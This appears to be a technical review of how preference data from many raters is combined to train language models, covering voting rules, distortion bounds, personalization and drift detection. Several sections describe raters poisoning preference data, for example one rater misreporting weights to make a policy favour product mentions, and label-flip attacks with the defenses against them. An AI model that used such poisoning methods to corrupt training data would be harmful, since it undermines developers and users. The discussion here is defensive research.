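| Maximum | 0.53 / 0.44 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.44 / 0.91 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.50 on average and 0.41 for the worst group, with an index of 0.87.

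Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule best balances fairness and performance. It has the highest average and index in the middle column, but the plain mean has a higher worst-group score there. In their discussion, they give the adaptive rule's worst-group score as about 0.61, which is actually its average. In the other two columns, the maximum matches or beats every other rule on all three measures, even though it rewards the policy only for satisfying whichever group is happiest.

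The rules barely differed on the prediction task. With Wasserstein distance as both the training signal and the measure, the worst group's distance was 0.06 under three of the rules and 0.07 under the maximum. The fairness index for this measure was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive rule probably used the plain mean nearly all the time. That would explain why the two rules gave matching results on several measures. Countries' answers in this dataset may be too similar to show what the rules do when groups want opposite things, a limitation Srewa and colleagues partly acknowledge.

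### Voting on the critics' rankings

A developer who doesn't trust the size of the scores can use each critic's ranking of the candidate responses instead and pick the winner with a voting rule. The options include the Borda count and the Copeland rule, both mentioned earlier, and instant runoff. Instant runoff counts first-place votes, eliminates the response with the fewest, transfers its votes to those critics' next choices, and repeats until one response has a majority.

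These rules need no common scale, but they don't protect the minority in the example. Four critics rank Z over X over Y, and critic 5 ranks Y over X over Z. Z wins under all three rules, because a ranking records that group 5 puts Z last but not how much Z harms that group. Instant runoff also eliminates X in the first round because no critic ranks it first, even though none ranks it last.

The rules differ more when the candidates include near-duplicates, which language models produce all the time. In the earlier example, 60% ranked A over B over C and 40% ranked B over C over A, and B won the Borda count by 140 points to 120 per 100 voters. Suppose the policy also writes three paraphrases of A, and voters order the four versions at random. Each version of A averages 270 points and B gets 260, so a version of A wins, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Copeland and instant runoff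 choose a version of A with or without the paraphrases.

Instant runoff is immune to such clones in general, because votes from an eliminated version go to the remaining ones. The Copeland rule is safe when one response beats every other head to head, but cloning can change its result when majorities form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

A pooled critic is also sensitive to near-duplicates, because its training approximates the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of paraphrases in a candidate set reflects how the policy samples and how the developer filters, so it shouldn't affect the outcome. They describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses in a crowded region share that region's weight. In the example, each version of A would get a quarter of the weight and B would win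 again. The method provably limits the effect of near-duplicates if similar responses have similar chances of winning a comparison. But the developer has to choose the measure of similarity, and a poor choice may treat two medical answers as similar when they differ only in the word "not".

### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Voting theorists use distortion to measure the harm from ignoring how strongly people feel. It is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best possible choice to that of the rule's choice. A distortion of 2 means that the rule might deliver only half the available benefit. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without assumptions about utilities, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion.

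Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite limits by assuming that people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y))

A larger β means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

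(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. Without a KL limit, ordinary training on a pooled critic picks the Borda winner, and they prove that its distortion is at most the square of this expression.

| β | Chance of choosing correctly when utilities are 1 and 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
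| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as users choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from any other. The minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time, so every comparison splits about 50/50. It is therefore impossible to tell from the comparisons which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

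Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses no other policy's would beat on average, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF with a KL limit can do far worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially in β. The example that shows this has three responses, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, but the starting policy almost never produces it. The reward model trained on the pooled comparisons fits those with c well and those between a and b badly. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so training can only shift it between a and b, and it shifts toward the wrong one.

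*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, gives a more favorable result. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compared and the responses that the starting policy writes. For RLHF with clipped rewards, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the natural log of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sets. If some response is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the policy's output, B is at least 4.6. If the two sets match, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

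Developers who train a pooled critic should therefore have raters compare responses from the policy they are about to train. The result doesn't determine which rule to use for rater groups, because a method can be close to optimal on average and still harm a minority. In the example with five groups, the mean chooses Y, which gives groups 1–4 almost nothing.

Separate critics could also do better than one comparison per rater allows. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split between strong opposing preferences, so it cannot support any rule that favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences, and therefore the best response under any such rule. This is another reason to record who gave each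 rating.

### Giving groups different responses

Each rule so far picks one response, or one mix of responses, for everybody. If the system can identify a user's group, it can show Z to groups 1–4 and Y to group 5. The groups then score 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.0, and every group does better than with X.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should learn individual users' preferences instead of aggregating them wherever they can. She writes that an average preference may match no actual person, and that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. *LaMP*, a benchmark for personalized text generation, shows gains of 15–30% from adapting to individual users.

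Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested an algorithm that keeps a distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups. It matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, including overlapping groups, with only one comparison per person.

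Brodkey and colleagues applied the new algorithm to 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion for six groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so optimizing for the whole population was worse for some groups than choosing at random. In a second test, a language model played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for the new algorithm, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a separate part of the data, and they included some whose tastes differed from the average, so the benefit may be smaller for other groups.

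The gain from serving groups differently depends on how well group membership predicts a person's preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if membership predicts nothing about them, doing so cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. The datasets described earlier showed that demographic traits are weak predictors of individuals' judgments of offensive language, so personalizing by demographic group may not help much there. Personalizing by cluster or with individual weights should work better.

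Personalization also affects when the developer should combine the critics. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that training a policy on one fixed weighting improves results for that weighting but leaves fewer good responses for other weightings. If the weights are stable, it makes sense to train the policy on them. If they vary between users or may change, the developer can keep a more general policy and use each user's weights to select from several of its responses.

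Opponents of personalization worry that nobody can audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea replies that developers can personalize within limits. She would let users choose style, tone and level of detail, add safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. The limits depend on whether a response affects anyone besides its reader.

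In the example, if Z is a recipe that makes group 5 ill, the system can give it to groups 1–4 without hurting anyone. But if Z spreads a false rumor about group 5, showing it only to the other groups doesn't protect group 5 and may make the harm worse. The developer then has to ban Z for everyone, but can still give X to groups 1–4 and Y to group 5. Some outputs, such as a public notice or a meeting summary, also can't differ between readers.

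In those cases the groups need one decision, and they may disagree about where to set the limits as much as about the responses. One option is to give each group a veto, which rejects any response that the group's critic scores below a fixed floor, and then choose among the remaining responses using the mean or a moderately negative α. In the example, a floor of zero rules out Z, after which the mean selects Y and α = −1 selects X. A veto gives each group a great deal of power, so the developer should reserve it for serious harm and check a critic's low scores against new ratings from the group before relying on them.

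## Guarding against raters who misreport their preferences

A rule that gives raters power over the policy also gives them a reason to misreport what they want. Strategic raters misreport their preferences when doing so brings the policy closer to what they actually want. Malicious raters want to damage the policy or plant a particular behavior in it. Careless raters click without reading. Collecting more ratings averages out carelessness, but the developer has to limit how far any rater can move the result to guard against malicious ones. Strategic raters will answer honestly if lying gains them nothing.

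An accuracy test can miss the loss of influence described earlier for groups with careless raters. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping the labels on a random 10% of comparisons lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank faster, halving when about 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for another.

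### Why a median discourages exaggeration

Suppose five raters report how many sentences an answer should have, and their honest reports are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The mean is 4 and the median is 3. The rater who wants 6 can bring the mean to exactly 6 by reporting 16. This rater can't raise the median, which stays at 3 for any report of 3 or more. A report below 3 would lower it, moving it further from 6.

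El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, credit Moulin (1980) with proving that the median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting. The proof assumes that everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal and that the number of reports is odd. If two raters have ideals of 0 and 1, the usual median is the midpoint, 0.5, and the first rater can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Adding a fixed, fictitious report solves this.

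### How one rater can steer a policy

Raters of language models compare responses that differ in many ways, rather than reporting a single number, and they care about the policy that results. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this with k raters who each judge n pairs of responses chosen by the developer. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, and the weights differ between raters. A strategic rater answers as if they had other weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, which is the raters' average reward.

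Here is their first example, with invented names for the features:

| Response | Detail | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |

Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only friendliness, each with a weight of 1. Option A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while option B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, the total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a welfare-maximizing method picks A and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike friendliness by reporting a weight of −1 for it, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The method then picks B, which raises rater 1's true reward to 0.75.

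The same lie works against the max-min rule. Suppose rater 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5. With honest reports, the worse-off rater gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B, so A wins. After the lie, A appears to give rater 1 nothing, so B wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues let the policy choose only A or B. If it can mix them, the policy produces B 57% of the time after the lie, and rater 1's true reward still rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

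A single rater can do far more damage by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about:

| Response | Accuracy | Product mentions | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Four raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 each. The fifth cares only about product mentions, with a weight of 1. If all five report honestly, A's total is 0.99 and B's is 0.1. But if the fifth rater claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, B's reported total becomes 0.995 and B wins. The true total then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and all of the remaining 0.1 goes to the fifth rater.

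This attack works because the liar reports a preference four times as strong as anyone else's. Rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall length would stop it, but not the first lie. That lie's weights of 1 and −1 would become about 0.71 and −0.71, and B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

Pooling the comparisons doesn't remove the problem either, because a pooled critic tends toward the Borda count. In the earlier example, B beat A by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 raters who put A first claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 119 points and A wins.

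### The cost of full strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. That limit is 20% for five raters and 1% for 100.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rule without randomness is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a training problem:

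1. Each candidate becomes a response with a feature of its own.
2. Each voter becomes a rater who gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest.
3. The response that the training method picks wins the election.

If the training method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule. The method must therefore either always choose one particular rater's favorite response or always choose from the same two responses. In the first case, suppose that rater ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method chooses A, which can give the k raters a total reward of about 1, when B would give them nearly k. A method limited to two responses can do even worse, because both may give every rater almost no reward.

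Randomness doesn't help, because a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over those two kinds of rule. For example, if every rater has a different first choice but all share the same second choice, choosing a random rater's first choice gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k.

The limit describes the worst case and applies only when there are at least three possible responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose between two responses at a time. The developer can then hold a vote on each choice, and raters can't gain by misreporting, because voting for the response they like less can only make it more likely to win. One such strategyproof rule makes each choice as a randomly drawn rater would.

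Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so in the worst case this rule achieves an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible welfare. It lost only a limited share of that welfare on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But it left some of the 2,387 raters of chatbot responses worse off than a policy that chose at random would have, though maximizing total welfare did too.

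### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie in exchange for higher welfare. Their method, the pessimistic median of maximum-likelihood estimates, has five steps:

1. For each rater, find the feature weights that make that rater's recorded choices most likely.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the rater was answering with.
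3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

In the emoji example, the median weights are 0.25 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features, so A wins despite the lie. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under its assumptions. With finite data, estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, which gives raters some room to gain by lying. The first bound limits that gain, with probability at least 1 − δ:

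gain from lying ≤ constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κᵢ is large when rater i's comparisons reveal little about features that some policy could use. The second bound limits the welfare lost:

welfare lost ≤ constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy's features for the rater whose data cover them worst. The first term is for using a median instead of a mean, and the second is for estimation error. Because the second term grows with k, doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant. With ten features and 100 raters, leaving out the constants, logarithms and κ*, the two terms are equal only when each rater makes a million comparisons. The bound may be very loose, but it doesn't show that the method works with realistic amounts of data.

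### Do the assumptions hold?

The method assumes that rewards are linear in features the developer already knows. This assumption can fit a critic built by training only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model. If training also changes the features, or if the features omit something raters care about, the guarantees apply only to an approximation of the raters' preferences.

The first bound also needs good data about every policy, because a rater who lies might push the result toward any of them. Ordinary guarantees for training on a fixed dataset need good data only about the best policy. If a rater only compares responses of equal length, for example, the developer can't learn the rater's preferences about length, and κᵢ becomes very large when policies can vary length. Raters can't manipulate κᵢ, because the developer chooses the pairs.

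The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the policy can set every feature independently. It then only needs to know whether each median weight is positive or negative, so exaggeration is pointless. Real features often conflict. Suppose a response can be detailed or brief but not both, and three raters have these weights:

| | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 1 |
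| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |

The method picks the detailed response, although rater 1 prefers the brief one. If rater 1 claims to give detail no weight, the median weight on detail falls to 1 and the brief response wins. The independence assumption also lets the method avoid the 1/k limit, since the proof of that limit uses elections in which only one candidate can win.

Another problem with the welfare bound is that its proof assumes the median weight approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which is false when preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The mean is −0.34, but the median stays at 0.1 however many raters there are, so the method maximizes a feature that a large minority strongly dislikes. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore holds only if the population's median and mean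 weights are equal.

### Assuming a fixed amount of bad data

Other methods try to limit the damage from false reports rather than influence raters' incentives. They assume that an attacker can change only a limited number of comparisons. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow changes to a share ε of the data. They fit feature weights, keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that those weights explain best, refit, and repeat. They then choose a policy that does well under all the weights that remain plausible.

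When the data cover every direction well, the bound on the lost reward is roughly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, the bound grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% then halves the bound in the first case and cuts it by only 29% in the second.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider raters who give feedback while the policy is learning. Their bound on the total lost reward adds the loss from ordinary learning, which grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, to a term proportional to the number of flipped labels. A fixed number of flips therefore matters less as honest raters add comparisons, but a fixed percentage continues to matter just as much.

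Dropping poorly explained comparisons is risky when raters differ. If 10% of the data come from an honest group with opposite tastes and ε is set to 10%, the discarded comparisons will mostly be that group's, provided the other raters are consistent.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defense that doesn't require judging the raters' answers. For the simple policies the paper analyzes, how much flipping a label would change the training signal depends on the two responses, not on which one the rater chose. The defense removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, where K is the most labels an attacker could have flipped. A softer version gives these pairs less weight.

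In the experiment, 48,000 of 160,000 labels were flipped. When the flips hit the most influential pairs, removing those pairs reduced the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target policy, the divergence was 0.118, only slightly better than the 0.130 from training with the same penalty for moving away from the starting point. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and setting K too high discards good data.

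All these limits become useless if most raters misreport their preferences slightly, because most of the data may then be corrupt. The pessimistic median discourages lying even without an honest majority, but it won't deter a malicious rater who doesn't care about getting a better policy.

### When honest participants differ

Researchers have studied a similar problem in distributed learning, where many computers send model updates to a server and some of the updates may be faulty or malicious. The server can replace the mean of the updates with a more robust rule. Krum picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The server can also take the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately.

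These rules limit an attacker's influence, but raters may still benefit from lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no minority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, but that, in general, there is no limit to how many times closer to their ideal one participant can bring the result by lying. The possible gain is limited when many participants are drawn independently from a suitable population. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that strategic participants would emphasize the most divisive dimensions, and that if everyone did so, the result would not reflect their preferences on the other dimensions.

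Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how robustness depends on differences among honest participants. A rule has robustness coefficient κ (unrelated to the coverage measures above) if

squared distance from the honest mean ≤ κ × variance among honest updates

Their formulas, without numerical constants, give these values:

| Rule | κ with 10% attackers | κ with 30% attackers |
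|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Geometric median | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.27 | 3.06 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Lowest possible | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Comparisons between rows are approximate because the constants are missing. If all honest participants send the same update, the variance is zero and every rule recovers that update exactly. The more their updates differ, the larger the error can be. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) notes that for a single shared model, this error remains even with unlimited data.

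Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules by first replacing each update with the average of its nearest neighbors, including itself. With n updates and f suspected attackers, each average includes n − f updates. If five raters report 1, 2, 3, 8 and 100, with one suspected attacker among them, the first four reports each become 3.5 and the last becomes 28.25. The median is then 3.5, which is also the mean of the four honest reports. But if the rater who reported 100 really wants 100, the mean of the honest reports is 22.8, and the method has discarded one of them.

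As with the critics' scores earlier, no rule can tell poisoned preferences from genuinely different ones using the numbers alone. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, call distinguishing the two an open problem.

Tracking raters' reputations doesn't help if reputation means agreement with the majority. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this with automated evaluators, raising the weight of those whose scores were close to the consensus. The results under attack were almost identical to those of a plain mean, partly because most evaluators' weights rose together. If the weights had differed more, an honest dissenter would have lost influence along with the attackers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a scheme that pays raters for matching one another,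 which would also reward a minority for hiding its views.

A developer can reduce the conflict by using one rule within groups and another between them. Within a group whose members want similar things, a median or trimmed mean limits any one rater's influence. Between groups, a rule that doesn't discard outliers lets a small group keep its influence. This makes small groups attractive targets, since eight colluding raters can control the median of a group of 15. Using two rules also doesn't stop a whole group from exaggerating its complaints under max-min. The developer therefore needs to verify who belongs to each group, and the fresh ratings used to check an unusual critic should come from independently recruited members.

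## Measuring change with repeated and fresh ratings

Fresh ratings are also the only direct way to tell whether a group's preferences have changed. If raters start to judge the same responses differently, the prompts, the responses and the critic's scores stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary classifiers. Without new labels, a monitor can detect a change in the inputs, but not a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. Alarms that use no new ratings, such as rising disagreement among the critics, can still catch other problems.

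The most direct way to test whether preferences have changed is to have raters judge the same response pairs at regular intervals. The developer sets aside a fixed collection of prompts and response pairs, called a probe set, and never trains on it. Because the pairs stay the same, neither new topics nor a new policy can explain a shift in the ratings.

### Separating change from noise

People give different answers even when their preferences haven't changed, so the probe set needs two kinds of repeats. Some pairs appear twice in one session, and the share of answers that change between the two showings, w, is the noise floor. Other pairs appear again in later sessions, where a share d of the answers change. A rater whose preference is the same as before still changes their answer with probability w. If the preference has reversed, the answer changes with probability 1 − w. So if a share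 c of preferences have reversed,

d = (1 − c) × w + c × (1 − w), which gives c = (d − w) / (1 − 2w)

If 20% of answers change within a session and 26% change between sessions, about 10% of preferences have reversed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that 32% of choices changed after three days, but its experiment had no repeats within a session, so we can't estimate what share of preferences reversed.

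Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the noise floor too low and the change look too large. Putting the two showings far apart and swapping the order of the responses helps prevent this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both in a small study of how similar people find two responses. It also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and raters gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Yet the same raters exactly reproduced only 16 of 24 ratings of overall similarity, so even attentive people vary in their answers.

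Some raters may have no real preference to reproduce. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some feedback consists of "non-attitudes", answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. If half of the answers to a pair change within a session, the formula divides by zero because the pair contains no information about change, and the developer should drop the pair.

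Raters' standards might even shift during a session. Ji and Chen (2025) suggest in *Pref-GUIDE* that people who guided game-playing agents for five to ten minutes rewarded exploration early on and later expected results. Their evidence is a set of plots in which similar behavior got very different scores, but noise alone could produce the same pattern. A developer can test for a shift by varying how far apart repeated items appear. If answers change more often when the two showings are further apart, noise alone doesn't explain the changes.

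The wording of the question also has to stay the same. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people rated four AI models after talking to them and then ranked them in the same sitting. People ranked their top-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. A developer who switched from ratings to rankings between two rounds could mistake that difference for a change in preferences.

A good probe set mixes contested pairs with one-sided ones. If a change in taste adds 0.4 points to response A's score, the share of ratings favoring A rises from 50% to 60% in a contested pair, but only from 90% to 93% in a one-sided pair. Slight shifts therefore show up sooner in contested pairs, while a complete reversal is easiest to see in a pair that used to be one-sided.

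### The kidney-allocation study

The largest study of this kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, collected judgments about kidney patients rather than AI responses. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new order each time. The results cover only the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

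The first measure is response stability:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

Someone who chose patient A in nine of ten showings has a stability of 0.9. Depending on the case, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when some features favored one patient and some the other. If 20% of answers are unusual, the earlier calculation implies that up to 32% change on a repeat, so the hardest kidney cases may have been about as unstable as the choices between AI responses in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

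This measure pools repeats within and between sessions, so it doesn't give a separate noise floor, although the design would allow one. It also overstates the consistency of people whose answers vary. Someone who answered at random would score about 0.66 after three sessions and 0.62 after five, because one answer will nearly always be more frequent by chance.

Keswani and colleagues found that people's responses were less stable when a case was close to a tie under their own estimated priorities, and they conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But random noise in the Bradley–Terry model would produce the same pattern, because choices in that model are least consistent when two options have similar scores.

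The second measure, model stability, compares a person's apparent decision rule in two sessions. The researchers fitted a logistic model to the answers from each session and had both models predict 10,000 random comparisons:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the stability is 0.7. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so the two models will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. But this estimation error should not grow with the time between sessions, and model stability did fall as that time increased. This is the study's best evidence of real change, but it is weak, because the rank correlation between stability and time is only −0.12.

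The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four types:

| Answers to repeated cases | Decision rule | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more complex rules |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
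| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

A median split labels about half of the people unstable however stable they are, so the table doesn't show how common instability is. The evidence for the last row is also weaker than it looks. It includes a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the shift in a person's weights, but the researchers measured that shift as a running total since the first session, and this total can't fall.

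People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The reason for the change affects whether a developer should follow it.

Prediction error rates were higher for people in the last row than for people in the first, by 16 percentage points for neural networks trained on each person's own answers using the Bradley–Terry model and by 5 points for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers. Much of this gap may be unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. A better test of change is to train on one session and predict later ones. In three of four such tests, errors for the last type rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was small, at less than one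 point per doubling of that number for models trained on the first session.

The participants were laypeople deciding hypothetical cases with no consequences, and even those who finished all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average. The study can't show how far preferences move in a year, or whether people's preferences between chatbot answers change in the same way. Two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually consistent.

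### How many ratings an alarm needs

To turn fresh ratings into an alarm, a developer can track how often the critic and the raters prefer the same response. Suppose agreement falls from p₁ in one period to p₂ in the next. The number of independent comparisons needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

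| Agreement falls from 60% to | Comparisons per period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,530 |
| 58% | 9,490 |

A developer can sometimes use fewer comparisons. If the baseline comes from a very large sample, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 760 new comparisons. If the same raters judge the same pairs in both periods, many of their quirks cancel out. In that case, if 32% of answers change between periods, about 1,000 comparisons are enough to detect the same fall.

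A five-point fall in a critic's agreement with its raters may reflect a much larger change in preferences. When a critic agrees with its raters only 60% of the time, a reversed preference often turns a disagreement into an agreement. If reversals are equally common among pairs where the critic agreed and pairs where it disagreed, a quarter of all preferences must reverse before agreement drops to 55%. For a critic that starts at 75% agreement, a tenth is enough to cause a five-point fall, so a more accurate critic is more sensitive to changes in preferences.

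### Adding up small changes

Comparing two periods can miss a slow decline in which no single step is large. The cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small excesses:

new sum = max(0, old sum + error rate − baseline − allowance)

The error rate is the share of comparisons in which the critic and the rater disagree. The allowance is the excess to ignore in each period, and resetting negative sums to zero keeps good periods from hiding later trouble. With a baseline of 0.30, an allowance of 0.01 and an alarm when the sum exceeds 0.05, a gradual rise looks like this:

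| Period | Error rate | Excess over 0.31 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In the fourth period the sum only reaches the threshold, so the alarm comes in the fifth.

Whether these settings are sensible depends on the number of comparisons in each period. If the true error rate stays at 0.30 and each period has 100 independent comparisons, chance alone triggers an alarm about every seven periods. With 500, it does so about every 60 periods, and with 2,000, almost never.

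The Page–Hinkley test is a variant for when the developer doesn't know the baseline. It compares each new value with the running mean of all values so far, subtracts the allowance from each difference, adds up the results, and triggers an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. The test can miss a change because the running mean moves toward the new values. On the five error rates above, with the same allowance and threshold, the rise is only 0.023 by the fifth period. If the error rate then stayed at 0.34, the rise would peak at 0.027 and never trigger an alarm. A long stable history before the change avoids this because the mean then moves slowly.

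Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007. The method keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part, so the developer doesn't have to guess how fast preferences will change. The threshold has to be high because trying many splits creates more chances for a false alarm. With 1,000 comparisons in each part and a false-alarm setting of 5%, the original formula requires a gap of about 11 percentage points, while a single ordinary test would need about 4.

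All three detectors come from industrial quality control or the monitoring of data streams, not from work on reward critics. They do not distinguish between causes of error, so an alarm may also mean that the group of raters has changed or that the raters have become careless.

### Why false alarms multiply

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. A developer who tests 20 groups whose preferences haven't changed has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the developer tests each group at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 55% then takes about 2,910 comparisons per group in each period instead of 1,530.

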